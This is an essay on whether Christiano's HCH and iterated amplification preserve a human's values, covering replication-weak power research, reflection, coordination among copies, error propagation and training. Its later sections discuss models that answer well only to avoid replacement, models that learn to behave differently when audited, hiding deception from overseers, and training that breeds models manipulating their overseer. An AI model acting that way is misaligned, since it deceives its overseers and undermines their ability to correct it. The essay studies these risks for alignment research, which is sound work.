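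Much of the best-known psychological research on how power changes people has held up badly. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, students who played guards soon mistreated students who played prisoners. Later archival research found that the organisers had coached the guards to be tough, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of power alone. In a 2006 paper, Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that people who had just recalled having power over someone were worse at taking another person's point of view. For example, when they drew a letter E on their own foreheads, they were more likely to draw it so that it looked backwards to other people. A replication project retested one of the paper's results with more than 2,000 students at about twenty universities and found no clear effect.

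The main findings on "power posing" also failed to replicate. An experiment with 42 people had suggested that standing in an expansive posture raises testosterone and the appetite for risk. A repeat with 200 people found that they felt more powerful, but found no change in their hormones or willingness to take risks. The original study's first author later said she no longer believed in the effect.

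Katherine DeCelles and colleagues reported in 2012 that power made people more selfish if being moral mattered little to their sense of who they were, and less selfish if it mattered a lot. Of all these findings, this one would matter most for choosing H. If it is right, power would widen the gap between Martin, who was honest for the sake of his reputation, and Ruth, who was honest because she hated deceiving people. But it deserves the same suspicion as the other results until somebody has repeated it on a large scale. Swedish lottery winners gave much the same answers about right and wrong as everyone else.

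None of these people had nearly as much power as someone whose answer might decide what a government or an AI project does next. The experiments therefore don't show whether Dai's worry applies to HCH. H might also hardly feel powerful, since he can see only a desk and two tubes.

If power or strangeness distorted H's judgement, the copy would still do what H would do in the same position, so comparing their choices can't detect this kind of failure, however severe. The natural test is endorsement, which means asking H at his desk, before any of this has happened, whether he would want to be bound by what he would do in that state.

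### Whether reflection reveals values or changes them

Christiano's idea of a person's considered judgement reflects the hope that more thinking brings people closer to what they valued all along, and sometimes it clearly does. A man who has defended his firm's pension rules for years might realise, after thinking it through, that he only ever cared about his old colleagues not being poor. He would probably say he had discovered this about himself.

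In an essay on idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is always something to discover. He imagines a robot whose instruction to maximise paperclips is stored in a particular slot. Engineers could make the robot cleverer and better informed without changing the slot, then check that it still aimed to maximise them. People have no such slot. Their wants, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and idealising them was meant to produce a clear set of values, so there is no independent record to check the result against.

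In one of Carlsmith's examples, a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it might call it brainwashing, while one who has read it would say that it showed him a better way to live. To separate persuasion from manipulation, Carlsmith considers asking whether a method would have worked whatever its content, as a drug or a hypnotic pattern might. But people who love the town they grew up in would have loved a different town had they grown up there, and that doesn't seem to make their attachment fake. The novel would also pass the test if it worked because of its content.

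The order in which a person meets ideas may also matter. Suppose H gives a weight of 0.5 to people alive today and the rest to future generations. Reading one argument always moves the weight on people alive today halfway to 1, and reading another always moves it halfway to 0. If he reads the argument for people alive today first, the weight goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. If he reads the other argument first, it goes to 0.25 and then to 0.625. In the tree, his recommendation might depend on which answer he opens first.

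Nobody knows whether real reflection works like this or settles down. If it doesn't settle, we need a reason to prefer one way of reflecting over another, and Carlsmith considers several. Complete information about the world seems the least arbitrary requirement, but H could have it and still not know how to weigh loyalty to his family against fairness to strangers. H could rely on his present views about how to reflect, but those might be muddled too, and if the right way to reflect were whatever he now thinks it is, he could never be wrong about how to reflect. If the right procedure is instead the one H would choose after going through it, nearly any procedure qualifies, including sufficiently effective brainwashing, because its victims would choose it afterwards.

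Carlsmith considers a definition much like HCH, on which what matters to you is what ten copies of you would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking every step. He asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. The same questions apply to the five-level tree. Letting the number of levels go to infinity removes one arbitrary choice from HCH, but somebody still has to choose how long H gets for each question, the library, the rules for sending messages and when H is copied. H might reach a different view about future generations with a day for each question than with an hour, and nothing in HCH's definition determines which view is really H's.

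This is a serious problem for the idea that HCH has the same values as H on reflection, because there may be several sets of reflective values for it to match. It is less of a problem for practical uses. As Carlsmith says, different idealised versions of a person might disagree about many things and still all refuse to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks. If every reasonable version of H would want the town's children to stop drinking lead, it hardly matters which of them writes the report. One reader of the essay, who found idealisation a useful guide but a poor definition of what is good, preferred to take small steps and have each version of a person approve the next. Someone could then object to each change, although many small approved steps can still lead to an outcome the first version would have hated.

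Carlsmith also insists that a person may turn down the verdict of his idealised self. A friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might be something like Voldemort, and Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to be guided by that self. If that's right, H could decline to endorse HCH's conclusions even if HCH did everything its designers wanted.

### An H who knows his limits

H could read all of this before he goes into the room, and he doesn't have to answer every question. He can report what the pipes would cost and how many children would be harmed, and let the council decide who should pay. On a hard moral question, he can say he doesn't trust himself to settle it in an hour.

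Christiano defended this kind of caution in a discussion about AI assistants. Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, had described a valet who helps a billionaire write his will. The billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he has a flattering picture of what he was like then. The valet could serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he thinks he was. Christiano chose the man as he is, and said an assistant should influence his values only in ways he would want.

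Dai objected that an assistant could do this honestly and still mislead someone. It might slightly overrate certain kinds of moral argument and present them very well. Once the user was convinced, the assistant would serve the user's new view, with nothing to correct either of them, and small errors could compound. Christiano replied that an assistant could follow this reasoning too, and be as careful as people would be about irreversible commitments and value drift. He accepted that it could still get things wrong if someone needed a moral answer in a hurry. He also thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries had caused more unendorsed change in people's values than AI will.

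HCH is well suited to this kind of care because H can always consult a copy of himself who hasn't heard the argument. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests waking several fresh copies, informing each of them differently, and letting some of them advise on how to inform the others. In the example about future generations, two copies who read the arguments in opposite orders would reach 0.375 and 0.625. H would then know that his view depended on the order and could say so in his answer.

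H would do best to adopt such a rule before anyone copies him. An altruist who has finished the egoist novel may see no reason to consult a copy who hasn't, but if he promised beforehand to do so, he at least remembers the promise. But a fresh copy may reject a conclusion only because he hasn't read the argument for it, and if H always sided with the fresh copy, he could never learn anything about what matters. The report on lock-in mentions an institution that prevents any reasoning that might shift its values, and so halts philosophy.

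Waiting can also do harm. Dai doubted that being conservative about values would work out well if every other field was advancing very fast. H can put off deciding what we owe future generations, but if people use the tree's other answers to build things that affect those generations, they will have partly settled the question before he returns to it.

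## Whether many copies with the same values act on those values together

H's values probably survive in each copy for an hour, but the town council gets a single answer built from the work of 111,111 copies who mostly never hear from one another. Udell assumed that this answer would serve whatever the copies care about. Large organisations full of decent people sometimes fail to act on their members' values, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption, though organisations also have problems that HCH would not.

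### What shared values make easier

Firms spend much effort managing staff who want different things. Someone has to check expense claims, sales teams promise more than the factory can make, and heads of department hide spare staff to avoid losing them. Copies who all want to remove lead from the water have no reason to do any of this, as long as their self-regarding values don't interfere. In an online argument about splitting up hard problems, Dai pointed out that economists' theories of why firms exist, and of where markets waste effort, depend on people having different interests. If everyone wanted the same thing, most of the waste those theories describe would disappear.

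In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue that a shared goal also changes how people go about their separate jobs. They imagine a man whose only aim is to bake a chocolate cake. He doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, but he does care if it melts while he is out buying cocoa powder, or if he breaks the eggs in his hurry to leave. Buying cocoa is an instrumental goal, so he has to do it without spoiling anything else the cake needs.

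A chef who cares only about his restaurant's success has to be even more careful, because he doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will order. He avoids wasting any ingredient that some dish might need, and he puts the eggs back where the other chefs will look for them. Clean plates and counter space are useful for nearly every dish, which is the usual reason to expect agents to grab such things. This chef leaves them for the other chefs, and wipes down a counter when he has time, because his colleagues' dishes help the restaurant as much as his own.

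One reader objected that the chefs are considerate because they share a terminal goal, and that instrumental goals have little to do with it. That seems right, but it doesn't weaken the case for HCH, whose copies also share a terminal goal. It is a bigger problem for a bolder proposal in the same post, which is to build an AI that has no terminal goal and just avoids interfering with widely useful subgoals. The reader expected such a system to turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots.

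The chef's good manners also depend on knowing what the restaurant is for and being able to see the kitchen. A copy near the bottom of the tree is given one question and can't see what the other copies are doing.

### How aligned people can make an unaligned organisation

"A giant organization made of aligned agents can be unaligned," Christiano told Dai in the discussion of Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). By "aligned" he meant trying to do what people want. He saw no automatic reason for amplification to preserve alignment, but hoped to find an argument that it could.

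It can fail even if nobody makes a mistake that a colleague would criticise. Suppose each copy who estimates part of the cost of new pipes adds 10% for safety, as a prudent person might. The copy above him adds up the figures and, not knowing that they already include a margin, adds 10% of his own. After six levels the estimate is too high by a factor of

$$1.1^6 \approx 1.77.$$

The council sees a price 77% above the real one and keeps its lead pipes, even though every copy wanted the pipes replaced and was being careful on the council's behalf.

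Dai asked why Christiano would call the resulting system unaligned but H aligned, since H would do the same thing on his own if he had the same misunderstanding. Christiano answered that a person can be aligned while carrying out a long computation that isn't. For example, a clerk might follow hundreds of pages of instructions, line by line, without noticing that together they find the leaflet that will frighten the most voters. His good intentions affect how carefully he follows each line, but not which leaflet the instructions select.

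A proof that the tree stays aligned would therefore need an induction. Let $P$ be some property of a system that answers questions, and $A_n$ the tree with $n$ levels below the top. One would have to show that

$$P(A_0) \quad\text{and}\quad P(A_{n-1}) \Rightarrow P(A_n).$$

If $P$ is "tries to do what people want", H may well satisfy the first part, but the cost estimate shows how the second can fail. To address this, Christiano thought one could either look for a stronger $P$ that H's way of working does preserve or change how H works with his assistants.

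### Tasks too small to show their purpose

Dai's doubts began with translation. A good translator knows far more about a language than she can explain, and she can use that knowledge only when she sees a whole sentence. If she saw only the word "bank", she couldn't tell whether it meant a river bank or a savings bank. Dai thought helpfulness worked in much the same way. When he tries to help someone while leaving them in control, he forms an idea of what the person is like, uses it to work out what they mean, and weighs the request against what they would think right. He can't put much of this into words, so he doubted that anyone could divide it among people who each see only a fragment.

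Suppose a copy is drawing up a timetable and wants to avoid disruption, so he asks another copy, "Which streets could the council leave until last with the fewest complaints?" The second copy looks up past complaints and lists the streets whose residents made hardly any, and the first puts those streets at the end. They may be full of short-term tenants and people who don't speak the language, whose children would then drink lead for another nine years. H would probably have spotted this at his desk with the whole plan in front of him, but in the tree one copy saw only the complaints and the other only the timetable, so neither noticed the harm to the children.

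Christiano already accepted some loss of this kind. To keep the system secure, he was willing to replace the human with what he called an impoverished overseer, who can respond only to the billion most common queries. Dai expected such an overseer to take language too literally and misread requests without realising it. The tree could try to learn what helpfulness involves from books, recordings and people outside. But it's unclear what the tree would then add to ordinary machine learning, and the same problem returns. If the tree takes in large pieces of information from people outside, it might corrupt those people and then learn their corrupted idea of helpfulness, while small pieces won't give it all it needs.

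Dai and Christiano disagreed about a case in which Dai asks an AI to make him some money and it hacks into his bank undetectably, because it doesn't know he would think this wrong. Christiano called that incompetence. In his view, the AI would fail to be corrigible only if it hid the hacking to avoid being corrected, or cut back on its usual ways of keeping people informed. An agent has to do those things deliberately, so he thought they would be much easier to rule out than ignorance. He hoped that an AI that reliably avoided them, and was reasonably competent, would be in a "basin of attraction", where people could catch its mistakes and steer it towards good results.

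Christiano also thought the wording of subquestions mattered a great deal. Suppose one copy asks "What does the user want?" and then asks another "What behaviour is best according to those values?" The second copy takes a rough guess as settled, so it has no reason to check with the user and may even treat the user's interference as an obstacle. Christiano would have the first copy ask instead what it should do, given that this is its best guess about the user's values. Even for something as simple as making toast, it would ask for the fastest method together with its pros and cons, so that no copy searches for speed alone. A tree that did this would need more copies to be equally capable, and Christiano wasn't sure it could do this at every level.

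This would probably have saved the children in the forgotten streets, if the copy drawing up the timetable had asked what was good and bad about each order of work. It also makes deliberate sabotage less likely. But the basin of attraction only helps if someone notices the mistake, and people would use HCH mainly for answers they couldn't easily check.

### Coordination without selfishness

In the debate about splitting up problems, Wentworth argued that large groups struggle mostly because they can't tell which contributions led to a good or bad result, a problem known as credit assignment. Economists usually discuss it in terms of incentives, since employees have a reason to claim more credit than they deserve. Wentworth thought the missing information mattered at least as much, and it would still be missing if everyone were selfless.

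Another participant supported him with a story from the early months of the pandemic. His housemates trusted each other completely, but they spent hours every week negotiating over walks and takeaway food. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. An outing with a risk of 50 in a million cost $50, and the negotiations mostly stopped. The housemates had needed to negotiate because they didn't know how much an outing was worth to one person or how bad it was for the others, not because anyone was cheating.

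Dai agreed that prices carry information, but added that people with different interests also have a reason to lie about them. Dai also argued that if coordination is difficult only because it takes a lot of work, HCH has an endless supply of workers to do it. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who broadly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He also expected H to leave out evidence against his own conclusions by reflex, as people do, and H's copies to do the same. A third participant suggested assigning 90% or even 99% of the copies to organise and check the rest. Wentworth answered that the copies would have to work out how to do this themselves, which seemed to him about as hard as the alignment problem.

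Dai was sceptical of HCH for other reasons, but he thought Wentworth was too confident and asked why shared values plus unlimited labour would not be enough. For a tree of any finite size, part of the answer is that labour is plentiful only at the bottom. The copy at the top still has only one hour, however many assistants he has.

Extra labour can trace a single copy's mistake through the hierarchy, provided a wrong figure is recognisable at every level. If the cost estimate is ten times too high because a copy at the bottom misread a table, a checker can examine the ten answers that went into the total, pick out the bad one, and then examine the ten answers behind that. The checker finds the misread table after at most 50 checks, even though there are 100,000 copies on the bottom row. This method would not find the fault in the cost estimate with six safety margins, because each of the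 50 answers would look sensible to the checker. That fault comes from how the answers fit together, not from any one copy.

### The same ends from different positions

Two people can also hinder each other because they know different things. One mathematical model of a person and an AI measures separately how far they agree about ends and about means. They agree about ends if they like the same arrangements of the world. They agree about means if the same arrangements give both of them power in Turner's sense, which is being well placed to get what they want. For example, if both want a house with a swimming pool, a large hole in the back garden leaves both better placed to get one.

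A reader asked about two builders who want the same house but can't read each other's minds. Each might reason that if he died, the other might build it wrongly. So each protects himself and stockpiles supplies, and they end up fighting over timber. The researchers replied that their model was of little help with this question. In their set-up, the person learns to act as if the AI did not exist, and the AI then learns the best response to a person whose behaviour is fixed and fully known to it. Neither is ever in the builders' position, so the experiments don't answer the reader's question.

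Copies in HCH compete for the attention of the copy above them. If that copy has 60 minutes and receives ten answers of 1,000 words each, he spends 40 minutes reading and has 20 left to think. If each of the ten writers adds 200 words to draw his attention to something that seems important, reading takes 48 minutes and leaves him 12 to think. Each writer is trying to help the town and, from what he can see, the extra words are well worth adding.

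A word limit would help, though it treats a crucial answer like a trivial one. A price could do better. Under Wentworth and Lorell's post, one commenter compared this to a warehouse that charges each product for the floor it occupies, so that a sofa taking up 4 of 4,000 square metres pays 0.1% of the upkeep. He suggested that a single mind running countless robots would set up such a market inside its own head, because nobody could plan every movement jointly. In HCH, let $v_i(x_i)$ be the value of copy $i$'s answer when it is $x_i$ words long, and let $L$ be the number of words the reader has time for. The total value is greatest when every copy stops at the point where one more word is worth the same amount, $\lambda$:

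$$v_i'(x_i) = \lambda \quad \text{for all } i, \qquad \sum_i x_i = L.$$

Suppose $x$ words on toxicology are worth $3\ln x$, $x$ words on the price of pipe are worth $\ln x$, and there is room for 2,000 words in total. Then $\lambda$, the value of one more word, is 0.002 for both copies, so the toxicologist writes 1,500 words and the other copy writes 500. Neither needs to know the other's subject or that the other exists.

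Each copy does need to know $\lambda$, which somebody has to find, usually by trying a price and adjusting it. Weak HCH doesn't allow this, because each copy answers only once. Each copy must also know how much his answer is worth to the whole project, and he doesn't if his task is small enough. A second commenter pointed out that the neat result fails when the value of something depends on what others have. For example, people want to be on whichever social network everyone else has joined, so with two networks there are two stable outcomes, and the price alone doesn't determine which to choose. Copies deciding whether to report costs in metres or in houses have the same problem. They would all be happy with either unit, but they need somebody to tell them which to use.

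### Ideas that spread up the tree

Udell, by contrast, worried that some questions could turn a copy in the tree against the project, and that this copy might then look for questions that would turn others. He considered this much more dangerous than copies meeting such questions by chance, just as a person is more likely to change his politics if someone chooses his library books for him than if he picks them at random. A copy could also introduce the problem by running a powerful search on his computer, since a program that looks through all possible texts or proofs can find things no human would have thought of.

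A commenter thought Udell's comparison with adversarial examples was misleading, because such inputs hardly matter unless someone is searching for them. He preferred to think of attractors, patterns a system returns to after a small disturbance. A pattern of flashing lights that made people pass it on would be a very poor attractor, since one wrong flash would ruin it. A rumour of betrayal survives retelling much better, because people who hear a garbled version fill in the missing parts from what they know of human nature. The commenter expected the strongest attractors in HCH to look like ordinary human behaviour taken to extremes. Udell said he had been picturing the flashing lights, and that the comment had changed his mind.

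For example, one copy might think that the matter at hand is too urgent for the usual caution. Each copy who believes this leaves out a few qualifications, which makes the next copy more likely to believe it too.

Wentworth described how such a message could reach the top. A copy far down ignores his question and writes that the person in charge urgently needs to hear something, with an argument attached. If the argument is gripping, the copy above passes it on, whether or not it is true. Suppose that 99% of the stray messages from the bottom row are dull, and each copy passes on a dull one 20% of the time. The other 1% are gripping, and each copy passes those on 90% of the time. A dull message has a $0.2^5$, or 0.03%, chance of getting past five copies to the top, while a gripping one has a $0.9^5$, or 59%, chance. About 95% of the stray messages that arrive are therefore gripping. This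 can happen without any copy intending it, and a copy who sends such a message may mean well.

One participant in that argument observed that real experiments would weed out many gripping falsehoods, and he thought HCH was especially vulnerable because its copies could rarely test anything. Dai added that an AI outside the tree could search for a message that looks harmless but leads some copy, several steps later, to ask himself a dangerous question. Udell admitted that he had assumed no such adversary would have access yet.

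### How far one distortion travels

Suppose that each copy has a chance $p$ of one in 100,000 of sending up a distorted answer, meaning one that no longer serves what H cares about. (The figure is invented, and ordinary slips would be far more common.) The chance of at least one distortion among 111,111 copies is

$$1 - (1-p)^{111{,}111} \approx 67\%.$$

This sounds alarming, but nine in ten distortions would start on the bottom row and have to get past five other copies. Let $q$ be the chance that each of those copies passes a distortion on instead of catching it. There are $10^d$ copies at depth $d$, each with $d$ copies above him, so the expected number of distortions that affect the final answer is

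$$p\sum_{d=0}^{5} (10q)^d.$$

| Chance that a copy passes a distortion on | Expected number reaching the top, five levels | With a sixth level |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.11 | 11.1 |
| 50% | 0.039 | 0.195 |
| 20% | 0.0006 | 0.0013 |
| 10% | 0.00006 | 0.00007 |

If copies catch half of the distortions they see, the risk falls from 67% to about 4%. Because each copy receives ten answers, letting through more than 10% of distortions means that every extra level adds more risk than the level before it, and a big enough tree will almost certainly go wrong. If copies let through less than 10%, the total risk stays small however deep the tree gets.

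All this assumes that each copy judges independently, which is doubtful when they are all the same man. Suppose that H always falls for half of the possible distortions and always catches the other half. A copy still passes on 50% of them on average, but five copies catch no more than one does. The chance that a distortion affects the final answer is then about 43%, instead of 4%. A team of mediocre strangers might therefore protect the council better than a tree of copies of one very sensible person, because that person's few blind spots are repeated at every level.

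Asking several times has the same weakness. The copy at the top could send each of his ten questions to three assistants, each with a separate tree below him, and go with the majority. This takes 333,331 copies. Even if no copy caught a distortion, the chance that at least two of the three answers to some question were distorted would be about 27%, compared with 67% before. But H again has to vary the wording to get independent answers, and hope that the distortion doesn't survive the change. A flashing-lights sort of message probably wouldn't survive it, but the thought that this is no time for caution might well.

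### Limiting the size of messages

If dangerous ideas take many words to express, allowing only short messages can keep them from spreading. The alignment researcher William Saunders explained this part of Christiano's plan in 2018. Christiano guessed that copies would probably be safe if they could receive only $10^8$ different messages, and probably unsafe if they could receive $10^{30}$. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, $10^8$ allows messages of two words, and $10^{30}$ allows about seven. A copy can look at only that much at once, though he can pass along longer material without reading it.

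Udell thought this was promising because it is hard to see how half a dozen common words could overturn a thoughtful person's values. The critic was less sure. Writing about tweet-length messages, he pointed out that a short message only has to make the copy above ask another question, since the reply can continue the persuasion.

The limit also adds a lot of work. A 1,000-word answer would become about 143 seven-word messages, and somebody has to find a way of doing toxicology in which no step requires a person to take in more than a phrase. Since the number of possible messages is finite, one could write down H's response to each of them and replace him with a table. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that a huge collection of lookup tables could do a task should also doubt that this version of HCH could do it. He no longer thought it accurate to say that the AI would learn to reason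 from humans, because people would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would learn that. This change made him more nervous about the whole approach.

Showing each copy only seven words also makes Dai's problem about as bad as it can be, because the copy has almost no chance of working out what they are for. A message would need to be long enough for copies to understand the purpose of their work but too short to talk them out of it, and it isn't clear that any length does both. Udell also suggested a rulebook that forbids dangerous searches, and a second set of copies who read the first set's notes for signs of trouble. The second set would roughly double the computation the tree needs, but it would allow messages long enough to understand.

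### Experiments with people and language models

In an experiment reported in 2020, Ought tested whether people could reason together when each saw only a small part of a problem. Participants judged arguments about film reviews, each seeing a single step of an argument without the review or the other steps. They exposed some false claims by picking out implausible steps, but they disagreed so often about which steps were sound that Ought considered the method brittle, even for short arguments. Christiano had tried something similar as a game. Two players made claims about a picture, such as that it showed a cat because the ears were pointed, and supported them with smaller claims about lines and angles, until the judge could settle the dispute by looking at a single pixel. After three rounds, he believed that the honest player could win quite easily. Both tests were small, their participants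 had nothing at stake, and they examined whether the work could be divided, so they provide very little evidence about whether values survive the division.

Language models make it possible to study longer chains. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a text written by a person, passed its output to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeated this for 50 steps. They used 20 starting texts and six models, all since replaced by newer ones. In some chains the model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, in others to write a new text inspired by it, and in others to continue it. They ran each combination of model, text and task five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

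To look for attractors, they fitted a line that predicts a property of the final text, such as how positive it is, from the same property of the original:

$$y_{50} = I + s\,y_0.$$

If $s$ is between −1 and 1, running the chain repeatedly would move every text's positivity towards $I/(1-s)$, and $1-s$ measures the strength of the pull. Suppose positivity runs from −1 to 1, with $I = 0.4$ and $s = 0.2$. After 50 steps, the bleakest text, which starts at −1, is at 0.2, and the most cheerful, which starts at 1, is at 0.6. After another 50 they are at 0.44 and 0.52, approaching 0.5.

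Perez and colleagues found such a point for every model, task and property they measured. This is not very surprising, because any chain in which the starting text's influence partly fades will produce a line with a shallow slope. The comparisons between tasks are more informative. The pull was weakest when models had to rephrase the text, stronger when they took inspiration from it, and strongest when they continued it. Rude or disrespectful language disappeared very quickly, while length changed more slowly. A copy in HCH who combines ten answers into one has more freedom than someone who rephrases, so we should expect some drift. But an answer passes through only five copies from the bottom of the tree to the top. Drift would be a much greater risk in the narrow tree in which 2,000 copies continue one another's notes.

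The models in these chains were not pursuing goals, and positivity is not a value in the sense that matters for H, but one result is relevant to choosing him. When the task was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Comparing single answers would have led someone to pick the wrong model for a long chain, and an organisation that chose H by reading his answers to one question at a time could easily make the same mistake.

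## Whether a model trained to imitate the hierarchy inherits its values

Nobody can run a tree of copies, so the town council would eventually get a trained model that approximates one. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that this kind of training reaches HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time. He separates outer alignment, whether we would like a model that pursued its training objective, from inner alignment, whether training produces a model that pursues that objective. Udell and his critic were arguing about outer alignment. A model that learned to give the tree's answers might not have H's values, even if the tree kept them perfectly.

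### One round of training

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described a working version of the training loop. X is the current model, and H works with several copies of it as a team. Four processes run at the same time:

1. H takes a question $Q$ and sends X a subquestion $Q_1$. He reads the answer $A_1$, asks more subquestions up to a fixed number $k$, and writes his own answer $A$. The computer stores the whole transcript, $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$.
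2. A second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning which subquestions he asks and what he finally answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from copies of X.
4. X learns to give the team's answer $A$ when it sees only the question $Q$.

At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions he could have managed alone. X learns to answer those first. Suppose it learns to read the price of pipe from a table. H can then ask it for several prices and add them up, and X learns to give the total directly. H and X together are always a little better than X alone, and X keeps being trained to match their answers.

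X is never shown the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues say that training discards the division into subtasks, so X may solve a problem in a totally different way, perhaps by treating it as a whole. They count this as an advantage because splitting up a problem is often inefficient. But Udell trusted HCH because H does all the thinking in it, whereas X learns only the results. Those results come mostly from a team led by H′, and H′ is itself an imitation of H.

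H's values are supposed to enter through how he combines answers. For example, someone comparing two transit system designs has to decide which risks are acceptable and how much a shorter journey is worth. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would pick up such judgements while learning to be competent.

Their experiments could not test this hope. They used five puzzles, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. In another, X was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to predict where an item would be after many shuffles. To find its position after 20 shuffles, H asks where it is after 10, then where an item in that position would be after 10 more. X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers,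 while the loop consulted H only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle.

H, however, was a short program that the researchers had written, and every question had an answer they could check. They said the results don't show whether people can divide up interesting real-world problems. The puzzles also contained no values for X to inherit, since the answers affected nobody's interests. The experiments do show that the loop can be stable, even though the model learns from a team made largely of copies of itself.

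### Different motives behind the same answers

Suppose the training data contain 50,000 questions about public works, and the team has answered every one honestly and to the point. A model that wants to help the person asking could fit these data perfectly. So could a model that wants to stay in use and answers well because bad answers would get it replaced. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two models and $L$ is the training loss, which measures how far a model's answers differ from the team's, then

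$$\pi_1(q) = \pi_2(q) \text{ for every } q \text{ in the data} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L(\pi_1) = L(\pi_2).$$

Both models answer the training questions correctly, so the data can't determine which one training produces. That depends on which is easier for the network to learn, and nobody understands this well enough to rely on it. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because both models would answer those correctly too.

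The problem of Ruth and Martin also arises when a model is trained to imitate the hierarchy. A perfect copy of Ruth has her values whether or not her behaviour reveals them, but a trained model learns only from her behaviour. If Ruth's transcripts contain no case where lying would have benefited her, a model trained on them could turn out like Martin.

Martin's transcripts may be worse than uninformative, because training a model to imitate them accurately rewards it for learning to tell when someone is watching. Suppose Martin checks his figures 95% of the time when he expects an audit and 80% of the time when he doesn't, and he expects one on half the questions. A model that assumes a constant rate of 87.5% predicts him less well than one that works out whether an audit is likely.

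The questioner in Christiano's *AMA* was worried about something like this, and had suggested that H might stick to the task only to avoid being thrown off the project. The developers want to convey a standard of behaviour, but the data record what a human process produces when it tries to follow that standard. The two differ in a patterned way, and a model could infer from the pattern what sort of process produced it. If part of H would rather send something else, the model is learning from someone who is partly pretending.

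Christiano's answer was to collect human data on the questions that matter. The questioner accepted that unfamiliar questions weren't exactly the problem, but thought they would be hard to avoid, since a question that arrives after release might reveal how rich whoever asks it is, or what they intend. Christiano's answer deals well with gaps in the data but not with a bad pattern already there, because collecting more of Martin's answers would only teach the model that pattern more precisely. However, the questioner had no evidence that models learn H's hidden motives this way.

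Developers could include cases in which a lie would help H and nobody would catch it. Ruth and Martin would answer these differently, so the data would then distinguish them. A model might still learn to recognise staged cases, but its training data would at least include examples of Ruth telling the truth to her own disadvantage.

Alternatively, the model may have no goals beyond giving its answer. Hubinger calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, regardless of the output's consequences. A myopic model has no reason to deceive anyone to stay in use. He thinks verifying that a model is myopic may be easier than detecting deceptive thinking directly. But a myopic model that imitated the tree perfectly would also imitate any manipulation by the tree, so the tree itself must still be safe.

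### Armstrong's objection about new tasks

Stuart Armstrong thought the phrase "preserves alignment" obscured a mistake. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, he pointed out that most systems are aligned only under certain conditions. A spam filter is aligned as long as it can't influence which messages people send. Even people are not always aligned with themselves, since others can get them to act against their own interests.

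Let $A[n]$ be the model after round $n$, $T[n]$ the tasks people give it, and $P[n]$ the policies it can choose among, which Armstrong uses as a stand-in for its power. He agrees that one can probably find a training process for which

$$A[n] \text{ aligned on } T[n] \text{ using } P[n] \;\Rightarrow\; A[n+1] \text{ aligned on } T[n] \text{ using } P[n].$$

But people train $A[n+1]$ to give it harder tasks and more freedom. They need it to be aligned on $T[n+1]$ using $P[n+1]$, and the statement above doesn't mention either. Suppose $A[n]$ looks up the price of pipe and returns a number, while $A[n+1]$ can also negotiate with suppliers. Checking that $A[n+1]$ returns the same prices on 10,000 old questions wouldn't show whether it would lie to a supplier to get a discount.

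This is the critic's objection about resources applied to training, with $P[n]$ in place of the set of plans $A(R)$. In the tree, the values stay the same from one level to the next because every node is H, but a round of training may change both the values and the plans.

Armstrong is right that no proof carries over from the old tasks to the new ones. Performance on the old tasks is still some evidence, and it is better evidence the more similar the tasks are. An organisation could raise the difficulty slowly and test each model on its new tasks before using it. Hubinger describes a check of this kind. Whenever the target of imitation changes, H examines the model for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, with help from the model's previous version. The overseer is then at least as strong as the team the model learned to imitate. Hubinger warns that the model could still become stronger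 than that team by compressing what the team does, and that hiding deception could turn out to be easier than finding it.

Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, propose a variant that has the same gap. A powerful planning model splits a task into parts, a human-level AI solves and judges each part, and the planner combines the results. A separate program checks that the combined result is correct, but nobody judges whether it serves human values, because it is too complicated. In their example, the task is to book a restaurant that suits everyone. Asking people what they like, finding a restaurant they agree on and reserving a table are each harmless, but a bad plan reserves a table at every restaurant anybody mentioned before looking for one they all like. Mai and colleagues call the assumption that good parts lead to good wholes the part-to-complete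 generalisation hypothesis. They expect it to hold to some extent but haven't tested it, and they say their framework doesn't directly address a model's internal objectives.

Armstrong also described two ways in which training could unintentionally create a manipulative model. In the first, H asks several copies of $A[n]$ for a plan and stops them all when he sees one he likes. The next model learns to produce plans that H accepts quickly. After a few more rounds, Armstrong expects the models to be extremely good at manipulating H, who would then have only corrupted tools for detecting the manipulation. Looking for corrupted models could make the problem worse, because it favours models that look uncorrupted.

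In the second case, H does the manipulating. He trusts himself with $A[n]$ but not whoever will be in charge of the more powerful models later. So he has his assistants work out which phrases would persuade those people, and he tests the methods on himself. Training then copies all of this into $A[n+1]$. H need not be selfish to do this. He might think it responsible, much as he might exaggerate to a town council if he worried it was about to take risks with the town's water.

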